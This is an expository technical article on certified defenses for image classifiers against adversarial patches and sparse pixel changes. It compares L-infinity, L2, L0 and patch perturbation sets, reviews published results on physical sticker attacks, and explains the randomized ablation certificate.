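# Certified defenses against adversarial patches and sparse pixel changes, and how well they model physical attacks

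## What the attacker may change and what a certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a small printed pattern, usually a sticker, that makes an image classifier mislabel the object that carries it. A certified defense is a classifier, or a procedure wrapped around one, with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change its answer on a given image. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) proposed the first such defense in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. Related work proves the same for any limited number of altered pixels, whether or not they are adjacent. Most earlier research on robustness dealt with very small changes to every pixel at once.

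In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from fifteen combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. Their classifier, which was right on 91% of ordinary test images of U.S. signs, labeled the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in every photograph. It gave the same label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from video filmed while driving towards the sign.

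A guarantee against small changes to every pixel is a poor model of a sticker on a stop sign. It covers changes to the sky and trees behind the sign, which the sticker can't reach, but not turning a red pixel black, which the sticker does easily. Eykholt and colleagues add that a camera may not register a very faint change once it is printed. Levine and Feizi point out in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* that slightly distorting every pixel requires direct access to the network's input. Someone with a sticker doesn't have that access. The sticker is in plain sight, but it can still make the network misclassify a sign that a human recognises.

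### The perturbation sets

A digital image with width W, height H and C color channels (three for red, green and blue) is an array of W × H × C numbers, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The set X of all possible images is then [0,1]^(W×H×C). A 32 × 32 color image, for instance, has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 values. A classifier is a function F that assigns each array one label from a fixed list, such as the 43 sign types in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of road-sign photographs.

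Let x be an image with true label y. The perturbation set A(x) contains every altered version of x that the attacker is assumed able to make. An adversarial example is an image x′ in A(x) for which F(x′) ≠ y. Three of the usual perturbation sets are balls around x, each using a different measure of distance.

- The L-infinity ball of radius ε contains every image x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each value i. With ε = 8/255, each value may move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between its lowest and highest setting.
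- The L2 ball of radius ε contains every x′ with √(Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²) ≤ ε. The attacker has one budget for the whole image and may spread or concentrate it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a sense of scale: a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8.
- The L0 ball of radius ρ contains every x′ that differs from x in at most ρ pixels, wherever they lie and however much they change. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a pixel once, however many of its color channels differ. Other authors count each channel separately, and under that convention a radius of 1 covers a change to a single channel of a single pixel.

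The patch set needs a different description, because it depends on where the changed pixels lie. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write it as

A(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ : r ∈ R, x′ ∈ X }.

Here r is a grid of zeros and ones as large as the image, with 0 at every pixel inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. The sign ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, so r ⊙ x keeps the original image outside the patch and blanks it inside. The second image, x′, is arbitrary, and (1 − r) ⊙ x′ keeps only the part of it that falls inside the patch. R is the collection of all regions the attacker may choose from. A strip of five gray pixels is enough to see the formula at work. Let x = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.7), let the patch cover the second and third pixels, so that r = (1, 0, 0, 1, 1), and let the attacker want white followed by black there. Then r ⊙ x = (0.2, 0, 0, 0.4,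 0.7), the attacker's part is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the sum is (0.2, 1, 0, 0.4, 0.7). (Some works use the opposite convention, with 1 inside the patch, among them the survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*.)

For a 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image, R has 28 × 28 = 784 members, one for each position. The patch covers 25 pixels, or 2.4% of the image, and holds 75 color values. With the usual 256 levels per value, there are roughly 10^180 possible patches at each position, so nobody can check every possible image individually.

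The attacker may leave any of the pixels inside the square unchanged, so the set includes the original image x. For the same reason, as Chiang and colleagues observe, a guarantee for a square also holds for a round or ragged sticker that fits inside it. Every image in the set for an m × m patch differs from x in at most m² pixels, so the set lies inside the L0 ball of radius ρ = m². For the 5 × 5 patch, ρ = 25.

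*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) assumes an attacker who knows the classifier completely and picks a new patch position and pattern for each image. This attacker is in one respect stronger than someone who prints a sticker, because a printed sticker keeps the same pattern in every photograph that a passing camera takes.

### The certificate and its quantifiers

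Write D for the defended model, meaning the classifier together with whatever procedure surrounds it. A certificate for the image x against the patch set is a proof of the statement

for every r ∈ R and every x′ ∈ X: D(r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′) = D(x).

The words "for every" range over the positions of the patch and over its contents. They do not range over x. A photograph of the same sign from one step closer is a different array and needs a certificate of its own. (Some defenses prove a weaker property, that any attack which changes the label sets off an alert.)

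The proof has to cover far too many possible changes to check one by one, and most of the work in this field is on finding ways to do this with a practical amount of computation. In one version of the PatchCleanser defense, 666 predictions on partly covered copies of the image are enough to determine whether the certificate holds for all 784 patch positions and any patch content.

Most of these computations are conservative. Cohen and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which determine whether the set contains a harmful change, from conservative ones, which either prove that it contains none or reach no conclusion. A conservative method may fail to certify an image that is safe, so a missing certificate does not show that an attack exists. Exact methods would remove this ambiguity, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that worked on networks beyond a moderate size.

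An empirical robustness test, by contrast, runs one chosen attack on test images and counts how many labels remain unchanged. The attack might, for example, adjust the patch pixels over a hundred rounds to raise the classifier's error. An unchanged label shows only that this attack failed on this image. Someone may later design a better attack, as has happened often. Chiang and colleagues, for instance, reduced the accuracy of one heuristic patch defense from 78% to 14% with an attack that took the defense into account. A certificate already covers every attack in the allowed set of attacks, including those nobody has thought of, so a better attack from that set cannot overturn it.

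A certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) states that its theory covers robustness, not correctness, and that it assumes the label is right when certifying an image. A model can therefore provably keep labeling a stop sign as a speed limit sign under every attack the certificate covers, so researchers report certification and label correctness together.

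### Counting clean and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that also have a certificate.

| Images | Label without attack | Certificate | Label under the attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | yes | right |
| 6 and 7 | right | no | right |
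| 8 | right | no | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | yes, for the wrong label | wrong |
| 10 | wrong | no | wrong |

Images 1 to 8 count towards clean accuracy, which is 80%. Only images 1 to 5 count towards certified accuracy, which is 50%. Image 9 counts towards neither because its predicted label, though stable, is wrong. Some certification procedures check predictions against the true label and would not certify image 9, but certified accuracy would still be 50%. Accuracy under the attack tried is 70%.

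What a defender would like to know is a fourth number: the accuracy that remains if the attacker finds the most damaging member of the perturbation set for each image. Call it the worst-case accuracy. In the example it is at least 50%, because no patch in the set can change images 1 to 5, and at most 70%, because the attacker already has a working patch for image 8, while 9 and 10 are wrong without any help. Images 6 and 7 remain open. Perhaps a cleverer patch would flip them; perhaps they are safe and the method was too cautious to prove it. In general, on a fixed test set,

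certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack in the set.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be very wide. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran PatchCleanser on 2,000 GTSRB test images against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. With a normally trained network, clean accuracy was 96.1%, accuracy under their patch attack was 74.6% and certified accuracy was 4.8%. After they trained the network on signs with parts covered up, the three figures were 93.7%, 85.7% and 60.0%. The retraining therefore raised accuracy under attack by 11 points and certified accuracy by 55. Before retraining, worst-case accuracy could lie anywhere between 4.8% and 74.6%, so the 4.8% doesn't show that patches can fool the model on the other 95% of signs. An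 attacker who targeted the whole defense would probably push accuracy below 74.6%, because the attack in the paper targeted the undefended network and placed the patch at a random spot.

The lower bound holds only for the test images. For new photographs from the same source it is an estimate, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way for a result of 60% on 2,000 randomly chosen images. A system on the road also does not usually issue certificates as it runs. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defense for classifiers that give one image several labels, has separate procedures for inference and certification, and reserves certification for evaluation. Xiang and colleagues certify only labeled images, because their procedure needs the true label, and they disclaim any guarantee for individual images in the wild. A camera approaching a junction has no true label, and the sign in front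 of it may already carry a patch, so this situation needs a different type of certificate.

The defender chooses the set R. Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker uses one square patch, placed anywhere in the image, and that the defender has a conservative estimate of its size. They note that defenses against L-infinity and L2 changes rest on a similar assumption, because they also require fixing the norm and radius in advance. If the defender certifies against 5 × 5 pixels and the sticker covers 6 × 6, the attack may well fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Two stickers at opposite edges of a sign also fall outside the set, unless the defender has allowed for several patches or for one square large enough to span both. A 5 × 5 patch covers 2.4% of a 32 × 32 image but only 0.05% of a 224 × 224 image, so the size in pixels means little without the image's resolution. A larger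 R gives the attacker more choices, so worst-case accuracy can only stay level or fall as R grows, and a certified accuracy quoted without its perturbation set is close to meaningless.

### Certificates that rest on sampling

Some certificates are deterministic, meaning that the computation checks everything the proof requires and the conclusion is certain. Others hold only with high probability, and the standard example is the L2 method of Cohen and colleagues. The defended model returns the label that a base classifier (an ordinary network that the defense calls many times) would give most often to copies of the image with random noise added. Nobody can compute those frequencies exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them from 100,000 noisy copies per image and allow a failure probability α of 0.001. They call the resulting figure "approximate" certified accuracy.

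The randomness comes from the samples the defender draws, not from the attack. With probability at least 1 − α over that draw, a certificate, if issued, holds against every change in the ball. The more images are certified, the more false certificates a given α allows. In their work on the L0 ball, Levine and Feizi use 10,000 samples for each prediction and α = 0.05, which would allow up to 500 false certificates on average over a test set of 10,000 images. When they repeated the certification on two datasets with α = 0.001 and 100,000 samples, the median certificate stayed the same size, so the looser setting had probably not inflated the result.

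A defense needs sampling when there are too many altered copies of the image to classify them all. For the L0 ball, Levine and Feizi give the base classifier a random subset of the pixels, for example 45 out of 784, and there are about 4 × 10^73 such subsets. Against patches, they can give it one vertical band of the image at a time. An image 32 pixels wide has only 32 such bands, so the defense classifies all of them and the certificate is exact.

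Sampling also affects the prediction itself. The proof by Cohen and colleagues applies to an ideal model whose label frequencies are known exactly. In practice, the system estimates its label from a limited number of noisy copies and abstains when the count is too close. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius could push the count towards a tie and make the system abstain often, even though the ideal model's label never changes.

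## How L-infinity, L2, L0 and patch sets fit a sticker

Image classifiers commonly take inputs of 224 × 224 pixels, which amounts to 50,176 pixels and 150,528 color values. In a photograph of a road junction at this size, a sticker that covers a 32 × 32 square changes up to 1,024 pixels, or 2% of the image, and 3,072 color values. Any of these values can change across the full scale, for example where a white sticker covers a black background. A guarantee against the sticker requires a perturbation set that contains every image the sticker can produce. L-infinity balls, L2 balls, L0 balls and patch sets can all do this if they are large enough, but they differ greatly in which other images they contain.

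An L-infinity ball limits the largest change to any single value. A sticker can change a value xᵢ to anything between 0 and 1, so the largest possible change is the larger of xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. Because the sticker may sit anywhere, it could cover any value in the image. The ball's radius must therefore be at least the largest of these changes, which is 1 if the photograph contains a fully black or fully white value. A ball that large contains every possible image. A certificate for it would mean that the model gives them all the same label, so no useful classifier can have one.

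L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, so a small sticker can move an image only a limited distance. If all 3,072 values in the sticker change by 1, the distance is √3072 ≈ 55.4. On a uniform mid-gray background, each value can change by only half the scale, so the distance is at most 27.7. The necessary radius is between 27.7 and 55.4, depending on the picture, and the calculations below use 55.4. An all-black and an all-white image with 150,528 values are √150528 ≈ 388 apart, seven times as far. An attacker with an L2 limit of 55.4 could therefore change every value in the image by a seventh of the scale instead of using a sticker. This is about 36 steps out of 255, over four times the common L-infinity bound of 8.

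### The midpoint argument

Certification at a radius of 55.4 meets a limit that applies to any classifier and proof method. Two images that the defended model D labels differently cannot both have valid certificates at L2 radius r if they are less than 2r apart. Suppose two such images, x and z, both had valid certificates, and let m = (x + z)/2 be the image halfway between them. Its values are averages of theirs, so they also lie between 0 and 1 and m is a possible image. The distance from m to each of x and z is ‖x − z‖/2, which is less than r, so both certificates cover m. The certificate for x then implies D(m) = D(x), and the certificate for z implies D(m) = D(z), which is impossible because D(x) and D(z) differ.

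Considering other points on the line between x and z shows something slightly stronger, that the certified radii of the two images cannot add up to more than the distance between them. For a single image, the largest possible certified radius is its distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

With r = 55.4, the critical distance is 110.9. Dividing this by √150528 gives a root-mean-square difference (the square root of the average squared difference per color value) of 110.9/388 ≈ 0.286, or about 73 steps out of 255. If two images with different labels are closer than this, no classifier can certify both at radius r.

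Many pairs of images that a driver would never confuse have a root-mean-square difference below the limit of 0.286. If an edit to the photograph of the junction changes only the stop sign, which fills 8% of the image, into a speed limit sign, the difference is at most √0.08 ≈ 0.283, even if every value inside the sign flips from one end of the scale to the other. A model that tells the two signs apart cannot have a certificate for both pictures. Unrelated photographs can also fall under the limit. If the values of two images vary independently around the same mean with standard deviation s, the root-mean-square difference is about s√2, which is below 0.286 whenever s is below 0.20, as is likely for pictures taken in fog or at dusk. Pairs with higher contrast can be further apart, so this argument doesn't prove that certified accuracy at this radius must be zero.

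The L2 radii that researchers certify today are far smaller. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two leading approaches for L2 changes: randomized smoothing, which is the noise-based method of Cohen and colleagues, and Lipschitz networks. A Lipschitz network has a known constant L, such that moving the input by an L2 distance d moves the list of class scores by at most L·d. Brau and colleagues give the resulting certificate as

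certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, they certified 22.4% of test images at radius 1, with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2%. A second model, trained for the smaller radius of 36/255 ≈ 0.14, reached 41.2% certified and 57.0% clean accuracy. An L2 budget of 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 values under the sticker, allows each value to change by 4.6 steps out of 255. A budget of 36/255 allows 0.65 of a step, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store.

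Randomized smoothing also falls far short of a radius of 55.4. The certified radius in the method of Cohen and colleagues is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, p cannot exceed about 0.99993 even if every copy receives the same label, so the radius is at most about 3.8σ. To reach 55.4, σ would have to be about 14.5, more than fourteen times the difference between black and white. Performance drops long before σ is that large, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a significant decline as the radius grows.

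### Scattered pixels and solid squares

The L0 ball limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so a sticker's contrast doesn't matter. The ball of radius 1,024 around an image contains every version of it with a 32 × 32 sticker, but also every version with 1,024 altered pixels scattered across it. In a 224 × 224 image, the sticker has 193² = 37,249 possible positions, while there are roughly 10^2169 ways to choose 1,024 of the 50,176 pixels.

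Some of the extra choices are very damaging. An attacker who may pick any 1,024 pixels can alter one in each 7 × 7 block, in a regular grid, so that every 7 × 7 square in the picture contains an altered pixel. The sticker, wherever it sits, leaves a full-height band at least 96 pixels wide untouched on one side. A defense can rely on such regions if it assumes the altered pixels are adjacent, but not if it certifies against the whole L0 ball. Levine and Feizi saw the effect when they applied an L0 certificate directly to 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 photographs in ten categories. Its clean and certified accuracy were both well below those of the certificate they had designed for patches.

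The midpoint argument also extends beyond L2. Two differently labeled images cannot both have certificates if a third image is in both perturbation sets. For L0 balls, such an image exists when the two differ in at most 2,048 pixels, because it can take half of the differing pixels from each. For patch sets, it exists only when two 32 × 32 squares can cover every pixel where the images differ.

| Perturbation set | Size that contains every 32 × 32 sticker | Two differently labeled images cannot both have certificates if |
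|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball | radius up to 1 (the whole image space) | there are no exceptions |
| L2 ball | radius up to 55.4 | their root-mean-square difference is below 0.286 |
| L0 ball | radius 1,024 | they differ in at most 2,048 pixels |
| Patch set | one 32 × 32 square | two 32 × 32 squares cover all their differences |

Two separate photographs will hardly ever meet the last two conditions, since sensor noise alone makes most of their pixels differ. Even the two versions of the edited junction don't meet them if the old and new signs differ throughout, because the sign covers about 4,000 pixels, too many for two squares or for 2,048 scattered pixels. The geometry therefore doesn't prevent a model from certifying both versions against a 32 × 32 patch, though this doesn't show that a practical method can do it.

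The patch set still includes attacks that no one could carry out with a sticker, such as patches that float in the sky and patterns too fine for any printer. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, used ordinary decorative stickers whose colors they didn't design. They varied only how the sticker was placed, mainly its position on the face and its rotation, using a search algorithm that needs only a face recognition system's answers and scores. In their physical tests, up to 98.46% of video frames were misidentified as the person moved their head. A patch certificate covers such stickers if they fit inside the certified square. A square sticker turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as an upright one, so a 32 × 32 certificate covers it only if its sides are at most 22 pixels long.

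### A faint change to every pixel

Changing every value in the photograph by 1/255, up or down, alters all 50,176 pixels, but nobody would notice. The new image lies outside the L0 ball of radius 1,024 and outside the patch set, although its L-infinity distance from the original is only 1/255 and its L2 distance is 388/255 ≈ 1.5.

A certificate for an L-infinity ball of radius 1/255 thus covers this faint change and misses the sticker. A patch certificate covers the sticker and misses the faint change. An L2 ball of radius 55.4 would contain both, but that is the radius at which the midpoint argument rules out so many pairs. At any radius within reach, none of these guarantees can replace the others. A model with both a patch certificate and an L-infinity certificate would still lack a guarantee for the combination, a sticker together with a faint change to the rest of the picture, because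 that image belongs to neither set. (Some physical attacks, such as a translucent film on the camera lens, also change more of the image than a small patch can.)

### Stickers against models trained for faint changes

A model might resist stickers in practice even if its certificate doesn't cover them. Perhaps training against faint changes makes a network rely on more robust features that also help against a patch. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested this on faces and road signs with three kinds of defense.

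- In L-infinity adversarial training, an attack algorithm alters the training images as harmfully as it can within an L-infinity ball, and the network learns from the altered images. Wu and colleagues used bounds of 4 and 8 steps out of 255. In a variant called curriculum training they started at 4 and doubled the bound up to 32.
- For Gaussian smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tried three noise levels and 1,000 noisy copies per prediction.
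- Their own defense is adversarial training against what they call the rectangular occlusion attack. The attacker places one rectangle of fixed dimensions anywhere in the image and chooses its contents.

The rectangle is meant to model someone who tampers with a real object and wants to avoid suspicion, which limits the size of the tampering but not necessarily its shape or location. Finding the most harmful rectangle exactly would take too long, so Wu and colleagues first slide a plain gray rectangle across the image, a few pixels at a time, and keep the position that raises the classifier's error the most. Then they optimize the pixels inside it. A faster version tries only 10 or 30 positions, shortlisted using the gradient, which measures how sensitive the error is to each pixel.

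For the face test, Wu and colleagues trained a network to recognize ten people in 224 × 224 photographs. The attacker, who had full knowledge of the network, added eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the pixels and optimized their colors in up to 300 steps. The undefended network correctly identified 98.9% of unattacked photographs. With the most robust L-infinity training, accuracy was below 70% on unattacked photographs and below 40% under strong attacks. With smoothing, it was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often nearly 0. Training on rectangles that covered about 10% of the image gave much higher accuracy than either method, though the paper plots this result without giving a number.

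The road-sign test used 32 × 32 images and stickers arranged as in Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign experiment. The training rectangles were 7 × 7 pixels, about 5% of the image. Each row below shows the best settings for that method.

| Defense | All sign types, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | Stop signs, 10 attack steps | Stop signs, 1,000 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 100% | 42.5% | 25% |
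| L-infinity curriculum training, up to 16/255 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Gaussian smoothing, σ = 0.25 | 98.2% | 100% | 70% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle training, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Rectangle training, gradient shortlist | 95.8% | 100% | 85% | 84% |

Smoothing did comparatively well here, with slightly more than 60% accuracy under the strongest attack, although its results varied so much that Wu and colleagues averaged them over five runs. The test had only 40 stop signs, so each sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points, and the gain from L-infinity training over no defense amounts to seven signs. The advantage of rectangle training looks more reliable. Wu and colleagues tried sixteen combinations of rectangle shape, search method and number of optimization steps, and even the weakest had 71% accuracy under the strongest attack. However, rectangle training reduced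 accuracy on unattacked signs of other types.

A third attack used a single square patch on the face photographs. With a patch covering 10% of the image, the undefended network was right 41% of the time, the best L-infinity-trained network 54%, the best smoothed one 59% and the best rectangle-trained one 98%. With a patch covering 5%, every L-infinity-trained network did worse than the undefended one, which was right 81% of the time. The rectangle-trained network that scored 98% dropped to 81% when the patch covered 20% of the image and to 24% when it covered 25%.

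All of these attacks were digital simulations. Wu and colleagues ignored printing and changes of viewpoint, which makes their attacker somewhat stronger than one who has to use a real sticker. The results are also purely empirical. The smoothed models' L2 certificates remain valid because the stickers lie outside the certified balls, and rectangle training comes with no certificate. Wu and colleagues left open whether anyone could certify robustness against their rectangles. Chiang and colleagues then did so for square patches.

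Eyeglass frames are thin and wide, and the stop-sign attack uses several small stickers, so neither matches the single solid rectangle used in training. The training still helped against both, and also against triangular and heart-shaped patches. A certificate for a rectangular patch, however, covers only shapes that fit inside the rectangle. To cover the frames, it would need a rectangle around the whole pair of glasses, which is much larger than 6.5% of the image.

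### Is the attack model to blame?

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for the poor results of the standard defenses. Training against L-infinity or L2 changes might be too hard to produce a robust network, or it might produce one that resists those changes but not physical attacks. To decide between these explanations, they attacked the same kinds of models with the changes the models were built to resist.

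On faces, an L-infinity attack of 8 steps out of 255 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%, while the network with curriculum training up to 16 kept 74%. An L2 attack of size 3 reduced the undefended network to 3%, while the most heavily smoothed network kept 83%. On road signs, the L-infinity attack of 8 steps left accuracy at 25% without a defense and 87% with curriculum training. These defenses worked less well against glasses and stickers, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the attack model does not match such physical attacks.

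The reverse test, L-infinity attacks on networks trained against rectangles, supports them. On faces, a 4-step attack cut these networks' accuracy to between 0.4% and 3.4%, about as low as the undefended network's 1.7%. On road signs, rectangle training helped somewhat, raising accuracy from 62% to between 77% and 80%, but a 16-step attack brought all of these networks below 8%. This is to be expected from the geometry, since a faint change to every pixel lies outside any set of small rectangles.

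Part of the mismatch is size. Frames that cover 6.5% of a 224 × 224 image can reach an L2 distance of about 99, while the strongest L2 attack in the comparison had size 3. L2 robustness at a radius of 99 would stop the glasses by definition, and the experiment doesn't show otherwise. But by the midpoint argument, two images with different labels can't both be certified at that radius if their root-mean-square difference is below 0.51, and in practice nobody comes close to certifying a radius that large.

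### Newer tests on object detectors

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies the same question in object detectors, which find each object in an image and draw a box around it. It tests how well detectors find people under three attacks. AdvPatch places a printed patch on the person, while AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the person's clothing with an adversarial pattern, which in AdvCaT looks like camouflage. The score is average precision, which combines missed people and false alarms into one number between 0 and 100. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the true one.

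Their method trains on both kinds of change. It adds faint noise of up to 4 steps out of 255 across each training image, and also puts a patch with stronger changes on about half of the objects. It divides each patch into 64 small squares and keeps the 32 to which the detector is most sensitive. The L-infinity training in the table is the stronger of the two versions they compared.

| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
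|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | L-infinity | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | patches and faint noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | standard | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | L-infinity | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | patches and faint noise | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | standard | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | L-infinity | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
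| DN-DETR | patches and faint noise | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

The earlier finding holds only in part. L-infinity training is still an unreliable protection against physical attacks: it lowered the FCOS score against patches from 53.9 to 29.9 and did nothing for DN-DETR against either clothing pattern. On Faster R-CNN, however, it helped against all three attacks. Against the clothing patterns it far outperformed ten defenses that don't use adversarial training, most of them designed specifically for patches, none of which scored above 6. (Against AdvPatch, two of the ten did slightly better than L-infinity training.)

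More surprisingly, when Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on square patches without the faint noise, it scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, 1.6 against AdvTexture and 0.8 against AdvCaT, about the same as with standard training. Adding the noise raised these scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5. Patch training's failure against AdvTexture and AdvCaT makes sense, because these clothing patterns cover most of a person's body and no small patch set contains them. Its failure against AdvPatch is harder to explain, and it contrasts with the success of rectangle training on faces and road signs.

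The training details may account for some of it. The patches could change each value by at most 64 steps out of 255, whereas Wu and colleagues allowed half the scale and a true patch set allows unlimited changes. Larger patches also made the results worse. When Li and colleagues doubled the width of the training patches, the score against AdvPatch fell from 78.3 to 63.4 and the score against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6. They suspect that a large patch leaves too little of the object visible for the detector to learn from.

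This evidence is again digital, except for four videos of people wearing the adversarial clothing. The teams that designed the clothing filmed them indoors and outdoors. The standard Faster R-CNN often missed the wearer, but the one trained on patches and faint noise found them in most frames.

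## Certifying against a limited number of changed pixels

Adversarial training can make a network more resistant to stickers, but it doesn't guarantee resistance to new attacks. Levine and Feizi developed randomized ablation, a provable defense against attacks in the L0 ball, where an attacker may change up to ρ pixels anywhere in the image. It hides most of the image from the classifier, usually including the few pixels the attacker changed.

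### Randomized ablation

The defense classifies an image of d pixels in four steps.

1. It picks k of the d pixels at random, with every set of k pixels equally likely.
2. It keeps these pixels and replaces all others with a null value, which stands for missing information.
3. A base classifier, trained on images with the same share of pixels missing, labels the result.
4. The defense repeats this for thousands of random choices and returns the most frequent label.

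The null value has to differ from every real color, including black. Levine and Feizi therefore store each gray value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so black is (0, 1) and white is (1, 0). They use (0, 0) for a missing pixel. Color images have six channels instead of three.

The proof compares the original image with an attacked version that differs in ρ pixels, using the same random choice of k pixels for both. If the choice contains none of the altered pixels, the two copies are identical and the base classifier gives them the same label. The labels can differ only if the choice contains at least one altered pixel. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of the C(d, k) possible choices, C(d − ρ, k) avoid every altered pixel, so the probability of hitting one is

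Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

The attacker can therefore change any label's share of the copies by at most Δ. If the top label's share on the original image exceeds 0.5 + Δ, it stays above 0.5 under attack, so no other label can overtake it.

With five pixels and k = 2, for example, there are ten possible pairs. A single altered pixel appears in four of them, so Δ = 0.4. The top label therefore needs more than 90% of the copies, which means all ten.

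A realistic example is MNIST, a benchmark of 28 × 28 grayscale images of handwritten digits, with d = 784 and k = 45. Eight altered pixels give Δ = 0.378, so the top label's share must exceed 87.8%. For nine pixels, the threshold is 91.4%. At twelve, Δ exceeds 0.5 and the condition cannot be met, so the largest radius this model can certify is 11, even if every copy receives the same label.

Levine and Feizi estimate this share by sampling. They use 1,000 copies to find the most common label, then 10,000 new copies to compute a lower bound on its share with 95% confidence. If 8,900 of the 10,000 copies are labeled "3", the lower bound is about 88.5%, which is enough to certify 8 pixels. If only 8,810 are labeled "3", the observed share of 88.1% is still above the threshold for 8 pixels, but the lower bound is about 87.6%, so the certificate covers only 7 pixels, for which the threshold is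 84.0%.

### Choosing how many pixels to keep

Keeping more pixels makes the base classifier more accurate, but also makes a copy more likely to contain an altered pixel. The table shows both effects on MNIST. The median certified radius is the largest ρ at which certified accuracy is at least 50%.

| Pixels kept (k) | Δ for 8 altered pixels | Share needed to certify 8 pixels | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
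|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 55% | 32.3% | none |
| 20 | 0.19 | 69% | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 0.38 | 88% | 96.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 0.67 | impossible | 98.8% | 4 |

On CIFAR-10, the best median certified radius was 7 pixels, achieved by keeping k = 75 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 78.3%. The same type of network without the defense reached 93.0%. Keeping 150 pixels raised clean accuracy to 85.2% but lowered the median radius to 4 pixels.

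On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tested 400 images of 224 × 224 pixels. With k = 1,000, the median radius was 16 pixels and clean accuracy was 61.0%, compared with about 76% for an ordinary network of this type. Misclassified images lower the median considerably. Among images certified for the correct label, the median was 33 pixels. The formula allows at most 34 for this k, so a better base classifier would hardly help on these images.

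Attacks on the MNIST model give an upper limit on its robustness, which can be compared with the certified 8 pixels. Levine and Feizi used an attack that needs only the model's outputs, and counted it as successful even if the model merely abstained. The attack had to change a median of 31 pixels on 275 images, so the true median robustness on those images is at most 31 pixels, and a better attack might lower that limit. The same attack needed 9 pixels against an undefended network and 4 against one trained to resist L-infinity changes, so training against small changes to every pixel made the network easier to fool with large changes to a few pixels.

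Hiding pixels gave larger median radii than replacing them with random values. In a method that Lee and colleagues published at about the same time, each pixel keeps its value with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random one, so nothing in the base classifier's input marks which pixels are original. This method's median radius on MNIST was 4 pixels, half of what ablation achieved. On ImageNet it was a single color channel of one pixel, while ablation's was 16 pixels, with all three channels of each included.

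Levine and Feizi explain the difference by how much information each copy retains. In their example, an ImageNet-size image must be certified against one changed value when 59.6% of its copies agree. Ablation can then keep 14,521 of the 150,528 values in each copy, or 116,168 bits. Random replacement keeps slightly more original values, about 10%, but conveys only about 50,590 bits. The calculation treats all pixel values as equally likely and independent, which isn't true of photographs, so the exact ratio between the two bit counts means little.

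### Several labels at once

Requiring the top label's share to exceed 0.5 + Δ is stricter than necessary when the remaining votes are spread over many labels. The top label's share minus Δ only needs to exceed the runner-up's share plus Δ. Levine and Feizi also give this condition, but didn't use it in their experiments because bounding the shares of many labels at once increases the sampling error.

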